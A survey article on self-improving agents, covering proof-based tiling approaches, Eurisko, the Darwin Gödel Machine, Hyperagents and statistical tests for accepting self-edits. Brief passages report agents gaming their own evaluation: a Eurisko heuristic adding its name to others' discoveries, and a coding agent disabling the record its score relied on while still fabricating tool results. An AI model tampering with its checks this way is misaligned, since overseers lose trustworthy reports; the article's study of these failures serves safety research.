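A stronger proof system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so an agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. The successor must then build something weaker still, and so on with every generation. One way to avoid this decline, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the definite level of strength with an unknown number κ. Relying on another agent's proof uses up one unit of κ, but since no agent knows how large κ is, each can reason by the same rules as its maker. According to a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no agent in the chain ever discovers that κ has run out, because none learns anything about κ, so each can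 always build another like itself.

Another approach restricts what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) separates endorsing a single judgement by another agent from endorsing every judgement it might ever make. It offers a solution to the first, easier problem, using a notion of "assertibility" in place of truth. To apply this solution to self-modification, it proposes letting the second agent think but not act. The dispatcher could then rewrite the code that searches for routes and proofs, but not the code that gives the van its orders. This leaves a part of the program that the agent can never improve, whereas Schmidhuber's design has no such part.

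In the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant doubted that the obstacle matters in practice. The participant argued that people adopt new mental habits, even basic ones such as explicitly using probability to update their beliefs, and convince themselves that these are improvements without running into Löb's theorem. The reply was that people avoid the obstacle because they don't know their own code. They can't specify when they will come to believe something, so they never have to ask whether everything they would believe is true. The obstacle arises for an agent that has such a specification and requires a proof based on it.

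This answer explains why people don't notice the obstacle, but not whether a machine has to face it. People change their habits without a guarantee, and a machine could do the same if it accepted some risk at each change. The case for proof depends on how many changes the machine will make and how bad a failure would be. Someone who revises a few habits a year can often notice a bad one and drop it, but a program that has corrupted its own goals may have no reason to change them back.

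### Probability and limited computing power

Yudkowsky regards the logical obstacle as a way into two deeper problems that the draft leaves unsolved. The first involves probability. In ordinary logic, learning more never invalidates a proof, so when one part of an agent suggests an action and supplies a proof, another part can approve the action by checking only the proof. New information can change a probability estimate, however. The seven successes in ten simulations of the river road support an estimate of 0.67, but the dispatcher has to lower it if someone reports a burst water main. A part that checks only the argument for an action therefore can't tell whether some other fact would reverse the conclusion.

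The second problem is that an agent with limited computing power can't examine every option, so it can't insist on the best successor. If it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may approve one that performs far below what was possible. A *meliorizer* falls between these two approaches. It starts with a fallback policy and replaces it with anything it can show to be better. The Gödel machine's switching rule resembles this, but Yudkowsky considers that rule underspecified.

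Later work treats self-modification as a question of trust between agents. In Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent's future self is part of its environment, and trusting it is the same kind of problem as trusting a machine the agent has built. The problem is harder when the successor is more intelligent than the agent, because the agent can't predict what the successor will do.

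*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with expected utility. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version when it has the chance.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent outwardly does. For every plan that includes self-modification, another plan then produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent can't gain anything by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in advance with a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

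An agent that chooses one response at a time has to trust its later choices, and sometimes it shouldn't. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, it should press red, even though two green presses would pay twice as much. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself to press green every time.

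A further theorem gives conditions under which this doesn't happen. Suppose the dispatcher could decide today to fix its response to tomorrow's weather. By assumption, fixing the response is worth as much as leaving the code alone and responding the same way tomorrow, so it can't be worth more than the best combination of a choice today and a choice tomorrow. If the dispatcher expects its decision tomorrow to complete that best combination, it gains nothing by fixing the response today. It can expect this without knowing what it will decide, as long as it knows the rule by which it will decide.

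The conditions are strict. Each modification may change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also expect its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best one available, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last condition. If the agent may undervalue its future choice by ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving the code alone. A designer who knew ε could therefore require the estimated gain from any rewrite to exceed ε. But the result doesn't reduce the error, and an agent that permanently underrates its later self may keep wanting to restrict that self's choices.

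For agents with limited computing power, there is no satisfactory theorem of this kind yet. Demski and colleagues hope to base one on *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Their agents choose what they would have wanted to commit to in advance, judged by their initial beliefs, but a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything because it hasn't yet had time to compute. They also expect any realistic theorem about agents that learn to include some limits on self-modification. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, since at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

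## Rewriting a procedure on the strength of tests

Before an agent makes a permanent change to itself, it can test the change on a sample of problems. The dispatcher could run its old and new code on a hundred simulated mornings and keep whichever version delivers more parcels on time. An agent that relies on tests like this needs no axioms and can adopt useful edits that nobody could prove useful, but it will also adopt some harmful ones.

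### Eurisko

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat built a program that edited itself on the basis of tests. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics using many heuristics, rules of thumb that suggested promising topics and experiments. Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM eventually reached a limit because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. The obvious remedy was to have a program explore heuristics as AM had explored mathematics.

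A field suits this kind of exploration only if the program can run its own experiments. *The Nature of Heuristics* gives molecular biology as an example of an unsuitable field, because a program of the time could propose experiments but not carry them out. Mathematics, programming and games were suitable because they can exist entirely inside the machine. Heuristics were also suitable, because a program can record its own behaviour and see how well each heuristic works.

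Lenat's *EURISKO* describes Eurisko, the successor to AM. The program stored each heuristic as an object with labelled slots, in the same format as the concepts it reasoned about, so one heuristic could inspect and edit another. A slot called Worth held a number that influenced what Eurisko worked on next, and results raised or lowered it. The journalist George Johnson reports that in a game of space battles, the Worth of an energy gun fell from 500 to 100, on a scale that went up to 1,000. Another slot, My Creator, recorded which heuristic had produced a concept. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied Eurisko to inventing three-dimensional electronic devices, and three experiments yielded some novel designs and design rules.

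One of Eurisko's new heuristics soon reached almost the highest possible Worth, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. It turned out that when other heuristics made valuable discoveries, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because heuristics could edit Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat put there. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

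The discoveries were real, so testing them more carefully would not have exposed the heuristic. The fault was in the record of who had made them, which the heuristic could change. Lenat's repair prevented such changes, but it also left Eurisko unable to improve one part of itself.

### The loop in current systems

Language models can write and edit programs, so a designer no longer has to supply a special format for heuristics. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a simple coding agent and replace the Gödel machine's proof with a test on programming problems. Their system repeats five steps:

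1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's test results and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on a set of programming problems.
5. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

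The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, since a later edit may turn one of them into something better. If α is the share of problems an agent has solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Suppose the archive holds three agents. The best solves 50% of the problems and has four children, another solves 40% and has none, and the original agent solves 20% and has nine. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.005. The agent that solves 40% therefore has a 72% chance of being the next parent, compared with 27% for the best agent and 1% for the original.

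An agent could edit its tools, its instructions to the language model and the order in which it worked, but not the language model, the archive, the choice of parents or the tests. The useful edits included adding a tool that replaced a few words in a file instead of the whole file, and a procedure that made several attempts at a problem and chose the best.

After 80 rounds, Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages.

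| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive; always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

When the starting agent made all the edits, the score on SWE-bench Verified still rose by 19 points. Ordinary search with an archive can therefore account for most of the full system's 30-point gain, and letting the agents that make the edits improve as well added about 11 points. These differences are probably not just luck, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks, which makes it hard to repeat.

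The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 problems that the system also used to choose parents. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%, so the gain was 16.5 points instead of 24. Such a drop is likely whenever a system picks the best of many agents by their scores on a small set of problems, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

The edits also improved the agent when it ran on some other language models. With a newer model, the agent the system found on SWE-bench Verified scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best agent from Polyglot beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points with two other models, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' view that the improvements are general.

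Even the tests were less reliable than they seemed. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its problems were solvable, but an OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found many tests that reject correct solutions, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Every version in the table used the same language model on the same benchmark, so these faults can't easily explain why the full system beat the others. But they make the absolute scores hard to interpret, and a system that keeps whatever scores well may learn to satisfy a faulty test.

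### An edit that fixed the score

Zhang and colleagues saw a clearer failure when they gave the system a different goal. The language model sometimes wrote out a made-up result as if it had run a tool, and they scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this. One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had disabled a record that the scoring depended on, and the model could still make up results.

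Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring code from the agents, and found that such edits were more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding it did not prevent them all, however, because the record it relied on was in code that the agents could edit. As with Eurisko, a designer has to protect the evidence as well as the code that scores it. Anyone who had looked only at the scores would have kept the wrong agent. The archive preserved both agents and every edit, so Zhang and colleagues could find out what had happened.

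### Editing the procedure that proposes edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can become better at improving itself because editing an agent is a programming task, and the tests measure programming. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. The step that suggests improvements is also fixed, and its instructions are written for coding agents.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combine the part that solves problems and the part that proposes edits into one program that can edit both. They see this as a way out of the regress in which each improving procedure needs another to improve it. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents remained fixed.

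They ran each version five times, for 100 rounds each time, on two tasks at once. In paper review, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, it writes a reward function, a formula for scoring a simulated four-legged robot's movements, and the robot learns to maximize that score. Agents practised by writing rewards for walking, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median scores on the final tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

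| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, but the starting agent makes all the edits | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
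| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If about half the papers were accepted, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.710 may therefore come from learning the format.

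In the most informative comparison, Hyperagents had a higher median than the version people adapted by hand on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. This supports the claim that an editable procedure can do about as well as one an engineer has tailored to the task, which would save the engineer's work, but it does not yet show that the editable procedure is better.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents in general. They took agents from the runs on paper review and robot training and had them improve an agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They prevented the improving agents from editing themselves, so any gain had to come from skills they had already acquired. Over 50 rounds, the median improvement was zero with the starting agent and substantial with the transferred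 agents. In a further check, nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes edits. That part had acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance, both useful for any task.

This is better evidence that the improver itself has improved than a rising score on a single task, which may come from ordinary search. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it shows unlimited or accelerating improvement. Their agents worked on a few fixed tasks, and the language model inside them never changed.

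### When useful edits destroy the ability to learn

An agent can also choose edits that improve every score it looks at and still lose its ability to learn from data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) explain this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* using the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of cases for which the family can fit every possible pattern of answers.

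Suppose the dispatcher predicts late deliveries from the amount of traffic at seven o'clock. Its rule calculates a polynomial in the amount of traffic and predicts a late delivery if the result is positive. Polynomials of degree 1 have a VC dimension of 2, since such a rule can only divide light traffic from heavy. Polynomials of degree 9 have a VC dimension of 10. They can fit any pattern of lateness in ten deliveries with different amounts of traffic, even a random one, so a perfect fit to ten deliveries is no evidence that the rule will predict the next one correctly.

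Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to past deliveries and often improves it, so a dispatcher that accepts every edit that improves the fit may keep raising the degree. Wang and colleagues' agents require a formal proof that an edit increases their utility, but this does not protect them when their utility depends on how well a rule fits a limited sample.

Their main theorem concerns all the rules that an agent could reach by editing itself in the way it does. For each level of accuracy and confidence, there is a number of examples that will be enough for any distribution of cases if and only if the reachable rules together have a finite VC dimension. Keeping the family in use at each step small doesn't guarantee this. An agent that considered only one rule at a time would always have a family with a VC dimension of zero, but if its edits could lead to any rule at all, the reachable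 rules together would have an infinite VC dimension.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. Wang and colleagues accept that modern neural networks often learn well despite being far too flexible for such guarantees. An agent that crosses the boundary may therefore continue to do well, but no theorem of this kind can guarantee this. They show that an agent will certainly cross the boundary if its utility rewards flexibility for its own sake and a more flexible family is always available. Other agents may cross it too if nothing limits their edits.

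### The two-gate test

Wang and colleagues propose a test that keeps an agent within the boundary. It accepts an edit only if the edit passes two gates:

- *Validation.* On data that the agent didn't use to fit its rules, the new error rate must be lower than the old one by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε allows for the luck of the sample, and τ is the smallest real improvement that the designer wants.
- *Capacity.* The new family of rules must lie within a larger family that the designer fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*.

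The allowance ε is proportional to √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the number of validation cases and δ is the accepted chance that the allowance is too small. Wang and colleagues do not specify the constant of proportionality, so the following example assumes it is 1.

Suppose the dispatcher has 10,000 past deliveries for validation and *K* is 10, which permits polynomials up to degree 9. With δ at 0.05, ε is √(13.0/10,000), or 0.036. If τ is 0.01, an edit must reduce the error rate by at least 0.082. The current rule uses degree 3 and is wrong for 30% of deliveries.

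| Proposed rule | VC dimension | Validation error | Improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 5 | 6 | 0.240 | 0.060 | Reject, because the improvement is too small |
| Degree 7 | 8 | 0.210 | 0.090 | Accept |
| Degree 15 | 16 | 0.150 | 0.150 | Reject, because the rule is too flexible |

If the allowance holds, the true error of the old rule is at least 0.264 and that of the degree-7 rule is at most 0.246, so the edit lowers the true error by at least 0.018. Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. An agent that starts with a true error of 0.30 and could at best reach 0.10 can accept at most 20 edits.

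A test this safe also rejects many good edits. The degree-5 rule, for example, may well be better than the current one. With only 200 validation cases, and the same *K*, δ and τ, the required improvement would be 0.52. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its strongest agents on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and its entire gain of 30 points would be too small to pass.

The calculation also assumes that the validation cases are independent and that conditions don't change. Deliveries on the same morning share traffic conditions, so 10,000 deliveries over 250 mornings contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones would. The capacity gate is even harder to apply to agents like those in *Hyperagents*, because nobody knows how to calculate a useful VC dimension for a language model that can rewrite its own program. Wang and colleagues suggest using an upper estimate, but finding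 one that stays valid when an agent changes several parts of itself is an open problem.

### Why repeated tests wear out

Suppose the dispatcher tries 100 edits that make no real difference, so its true success rate stays at 70%, and tests each on the same 200 simulated mornings. If each edit only reshuffles which mornings go well, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the best will probably be near 78%. The dispatcher then adopts an edit that seems to gain 8 points but has no real benefit. If it then designs more edits by studying its failures on those 200 mornings, its procedure will fit those mornings more and more closely.

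New data for each edit would prevent this, but a test with a 5% chance of passing a useless edit will still pass at least one of 100 useless edits with a probability of 99.4%. The dispatcher may also look at the results after each morning and stop as soon as they seem good enough. A standard test is valid only for a number of mornings chosen in advance, and repeated checking gives a useless edit many more chances to pass.

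The two-gate test lets an agent reuse the same validation data for many edits, because its wide allowance covers every rule in the permitted family at once. Reuse is valid only if the designer fixed that family and the thresholds before seeing the data. If the validation results influenced either, the agent needs new data or a special method for reusing the old data.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead uses tests that remain valid however often the agent looks at the results. Such a test works like a series of bets. The dispatcher starts with a stake of 1 and runs its old and new code on fresh mornings. On each morning when only one version succeeds, it bets 40% of its stake that the new version is the one that succeeded. A win multiplies the stake by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. If the new version is no better, the stake can't be expected to grow, and a 1939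 theorem by Jean Ville implies that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the dispatcher can check after every bet and accept the edit as soon as the stake reaches 20, which it does after 17 wins and 5 losses.

To cover many edits, the designer sets a total error budget and gives each edit a share. One schedule gives edit number *k* a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than 1. With a total budget of 5%, the first edit gets 2.5% and needs a stake of 40, while the tenth needs a stake of 2,200. If there are 5 losses, reaching these stakes takes 19 and 31 wins respectively. The agent records the result for each edit as a certificate, so others can later check why it accepted the edit and how much of the budget remains.

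The Statistical Gödel Machine, a 2025 system by Wu and colleagues, already used tests of this kind with a shared error budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* adds a correction for cases where an agent's edits change the data on which it is later judged. It also lets the agent write its own tests for a programming problem, but counts a test only if the unrepaired program fails it. The official tests serve only to measure the final result.

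On 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the additional mechanisms modestly raised the number solved, from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, and the choice of language model made a larger difference than the mechanisms did. The paper takes its guarantees from published work on agents in a world they don't control. It conjectures, but does not prove, that these guarantees still hold when an agent produces its own data and tests.

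A certificate also covers only what its test measures. If the dispatcher bets on punctuality, its certificates give no evidence of how safely the van drives, and an agent can stop behaving safely while passing every test.

### Whether the loop itself should be open to change

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that fixed loops will limit such agents. People design these loops for particular tasks, so the loops transfer poorly to other tasks and may not keep up as the agent becomes more capable. They think an agent should instead assess its own abilities, decide what to learn and how, and use its experience of learning to learn better. They find that most existing agents rely on human-written procedures for these jobs.

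*Hyperagents* supports part of this argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine failed at paper review until people adapted its fixed instructions, while agents that could edit those instructions succeeded without such help. But this evidence concerns only the step that proposes edits. A bad proposal step wastes time on poor suggestions, which a sound test can reject, whereas a bad change to the test may let every later error through.

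Letting agents change more of the loop also makes progress harder to measure. To find out whether its agents had become better at making improvements, *Hyperagents* had to keep them fixed during the comparison and use tests they couldn't edit. The search would also take longer. A new way of choosing parents shows its value only after many generations, so judging one such change may require a whole run, and a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified already took two weeks. Liu and van der Schaar themselves treat evaluating such learning, and dividing the work between people and agents, as unsolved problems.

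Wang and colleagues face the same difficulty with their two gates, since an agent that wants to pass more edits has a reason to weaken them. They suggest making the gates uneditable, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring any edit to the gates to preserve the limit on capacity. Lenat chose the first option for Eurisko. An uneditable test would stop the dispatcher from cutting its test from a hundred simulated mornings to five, but also from lengthening it to a thousand when it has a faster computer. Requiring edits to preserve the capacity limit would allow the longer test, but something would still have to check that they do, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved that regress.

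## Checking beliefs for bias from selective deliberation

In the earlier example, the best of 100 useless edits looked 8 points better than the code it replaced, even though the test was fair to every edit. The dispatcher's mistake was to believe the highest of 100 results. An agent does the same on a smaller scale whenever it estimates the value of several options and takes the one that looks best. It also uses its results to decide which options to examine further and when to stop. Both habits can distort what it believes.

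### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate taken alone is right on average. The name "optimizer's curse" seems to come from their paper, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

Suppose the dispatcher compares three equally good routes, each with a true value of 0. It simulates each route a few times, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is the largest of the three errors, which averages 3/(2√π), or 0.85, so on average the dispatcher expects 0.85 and gets 0. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for other numbers of options, where the average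 disappointment is 0.56 with two, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. Let *e* stand for an estimate and *v* for a true value. Let option *i* have the highest estimate and option *j* the highest true value. Then

*e*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ ≥ *e*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ ≥ *e*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ

The first step holds because *v*ⱼ is at least as large as *v*ᵢ, and the second because *e*ᵢ is at least as large as *e*ⱼ. The last expression is the error in the estimate of the truly best option. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero, and the disappointment on the left must average zero or more. The proof doesn't require normal or independent errors.

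The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave these disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler fixed in a published correction (2007). The original figures therefore make the disappointment seem to shrink much faster than it does as the options move apart.

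Errors do less harm when all the estimates share them. If the dispatcher bases all its estimates on one traffic forecast, a bad forecast raises or lowers them together and doesn't favor any route. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent then picks an option with an estimate that is too high. If the errors always match, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average.

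### Correcting for selection

Routes usually do differ in value, so suppose the true values of the three routes also vary, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each estimate is now the sum of a true value and an error, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 × 1.41, or 1.20. Half of the variance comes from real differences between routes and half from error, so on average only half of an estimate's distance from 0 is real. The chosen route is therefore worth 0.60 on average. If the dispatcher halves every estimate, the estimate for the chosen route also averages 0.60, which matches the route's average true value.

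Halving is the Bayesian correction for this case. In general, when both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + (variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)) × (estimate − prior mean)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. It removes the optimizer's curse because the corrected figure is the route's expected value given all the estimates. Those estimates already show which route ranked first, so ranking first is no further reason to lower a route's value. For the same reason, the correction doesn't depend on how many routes the agent compares. With ten routes, the highest raw estimate averages 2.18 and the chosen route's true value averages 1.09.

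If every estimate is equally reliable, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, but otherwise it can change which option the agent chooses. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.2 shrinks to 1.0. The agent should then choose the option with the lower but more accurate estimate, so the correction improves the decision as well as the forecast, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also notes.

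The correction depends on the prior. Suppose the dispatcher halves its estimates. If the true values have a variance of only 0.25, its halved estimate for the chosen route will average 0.47, while the route's true value will average 0.19, so the dispatcher will still be too optimistic. If the variance is 4, the averages will be 0.95 and 1.51, and the dispatcher will be too pessimistic.

### Stopping while ahead

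An agent can also mislead itself about a single option through its choice of when to stop. In the worked example, a risky option succeeds with a chance of either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent simulates it until *d*, successes minus failures, reaches 2 or −2. A run that ends at 2 after *k* pairs of simulations contains *k* + 1 successes, so its observed success rate is (*k* + 1)/(2*k*) = 1/2 + 1/(2*k*). Each pair ends the run with probability 5/9, whether the true chance is 1/3 or 2/3, so a run lasts exactly *k* pairs with probability 5/9 × (4/9)ᵏ⁻¹.

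| Simulations | Successes | Share of runs that end at *d* = 2 | Observed success rate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 55.6% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3 | 24.7% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 4 | 11.0% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.9% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 10 or more | 6 or more | 3.9% | 0.60 or less | 0.60 |

The average of 1/*k* over these runs is 5/4 × ln(9/5), or 0.735, so the observed success rate averages 0.5 + 0.735/2, or 0.87. But at *d* = 2 the odds that the true chance is 2/3 are 4 to 1, so the option's true success rate averages 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 1/3, or 0.60. The average observed rate is even higher than 2/3, the highest chance that the agent considers possible. Although none of the simulations was faulty, the observed rate is too high because the agent stopped counting as soon as successes were two ahead, which happened after two trials more than half the time.

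The Bayesian estimate is 0.60 in every row, because Hay and colleagues' formula for the odds depends only on *d*. The agent doesn't need to adjust for its stopping rule. Its decision to stop depended only on results it has already taken into account, so the decision is no further evidence about the option.

The bias returns if the agent's prior is wrong. If only one risky option in ten is good, the odds that a risky option is good at *d* = 2 are 4 to 9 instead of 4 to 1, and the option is worth 0.44. An agent that still assumes half are good will estimate its value at 0.60 and choose it over the safe option, which is worth 0.5.

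An incomplete record can cause the same error even when the prior is right. Suppose the agent deletes its results and starts again whenever *d* reaches −2, and stops once a run reaches 2. Every option eventually produces such a run, so the surviving record contains no information, and the risky option is still worth 0.50 on average. If the agent has forgotten how it produced the record, it will see *d* = 2 and estimate the option's value at 0.60. It could avoid the error by keeping all its results or remembering the deletion rule, but an agent that clears failed attempts from its memory to save space may do neither.

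### Options that get no second look

An agent usually stops examining an option that looks bad, so it never finds out if the early results were merely unlucky. Researchers who study learning call the resulting pessimism the *hot stove effect*. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that sampling the option less often is enough to cause the effect, even if the learner doesn't avoid it completely.

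In his main illustration, a learner samples an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Suppose the first two average 1. Ten further samples with a mean of 0 reduce the expected overall average to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single extra sample brings the expected average back only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the learner dilutes a good start much more than a bad one. With *k* first samples, then *h* more after a positive start or *l* more after a negative one, and a standard deviation of σ, the average bias is

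−σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / (√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*))

This gives −0.14 here, and 59% of learners end with an average below 0. Denrell proves that the average is too low for any distribution of payoffs if higher early results lead to more samples. Learners who give more weight to recent results have the same bias.

Bayesian learners avoid part of the problem. Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average, whatever rule they use to decide how many more samples to take. But if payoffs and true values are normally distributed and better early beliefs lead to more samples, most learners still end up with beliefs below the prior mean. When he repeated the illustration with true values that varied around 0, 53% of Bayesian learners ended with negative beliefs, or 58% when payoffs were noisier. The pessimists outnumber the optimists, but their beliefs are less extreme because they have fewer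 samples, so the average is still right.

*Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (Le Mens and Denrell, 2011) proves that this process can produce systematic errors even in people who process their information perfectly and know how they came to have it. This happens when the search is "interested", meaning that the searcher also cares about the payoffs of the samples. The paper uses this result to explain why people may favour popular alternatives, or members of their own group, without any prejudice in how they reason. A program that only simulates doesn't receive the payoffs it samples, so the proof applies to it less directly. But each simulation takes time, so there is still a reason for the program to neglect options that look bad, and Denrell's results require only this neglect.

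In the worked example, with 1,000 risky options, half of them good, 500 runs end at *d* = 2 and 500 at −2. The agent accepts 100 bad options and rejects 100 good ones. It can drop the bad ones after using them and seeing what they yield, but it never uses the options it rejected, so it keeps missing 100 that would yield 0.67 instead of 0.5.

The agent's estimate of 0.40 is still correct on average for the 500 rejected options, of which 400 are bad. To find the other 100, the agent would have to think about the rejected options again, because adjusting the estimate wouldn't identify them. Suppose it resumes simulating a rejected option until *d* reaches 2 or −4. This takes 5.7 simulations on average, which lowers its payoff by 0.028 in total. About 19% of the time, *d* reaches 2, and the risky option is then worth 0.10 more than the safe one. The expected gain is therefore 0.019 each time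 the agent faces the option, so resuming is worthwhile only if it will face the same option at least twice.

### Opposite biases in the same data

Raw averages can be too low for every option and still too high for the one the agent chooses. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that the averages are too low under any sampling rule that meets two conditions. A higher average for an option must never make the agent less likely to sample it, and when the agent passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which other option it samples. Most common bandit rules meet both conditions.

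In the simplest example from Nie and colleagues, an agent tries two options once each and then gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. If both options really succeed half the time, their formula gives an expected average of 0.4375 for each. But the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.6875, which is too high. It is 1 if both first trials succeed, 0.75 on average if only one does, and 0.25 on average if neither does. The two results are compatible because the leading option differs from run to run. Each option is overestimated in the runs where it leads and underestimated more heavily in the others.

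Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate the causes. Sampling promising options more often makes averages too low, while stopping when results look good and reporting the best-looking option both make them too high. For an option fixed in advance, they show that

bias = −covariance(average, number of samples) / expected number of samples

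If an agent takes more samples after good results, the number of samples covaries positively with their average, so its estimate is biased downward. An agent that stops at its first success has an upward bias, because its shortest runs have the highest averages. If its true success rate is 0.5, the rate it observes in a run is 0.69 on average.

When all three practices are present, the net bias can have either sign. For lil'UCB, a bandit rule for finding the best option, Shin and colleagues prove that the average of the option it reports is always too high. They call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, who might conclude that averages from adaptively collected data are always too low. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which option the average describes and how the agent decided to stop.

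More sampling doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy rule, which always samples the option with the highest average so far. With five options and payoffs that had a standard deviation of 1, the bias was −0.35 after 20 rounds and still −0.21 after 1,000, because the rule had stopped sampling the options whose averages were too low.

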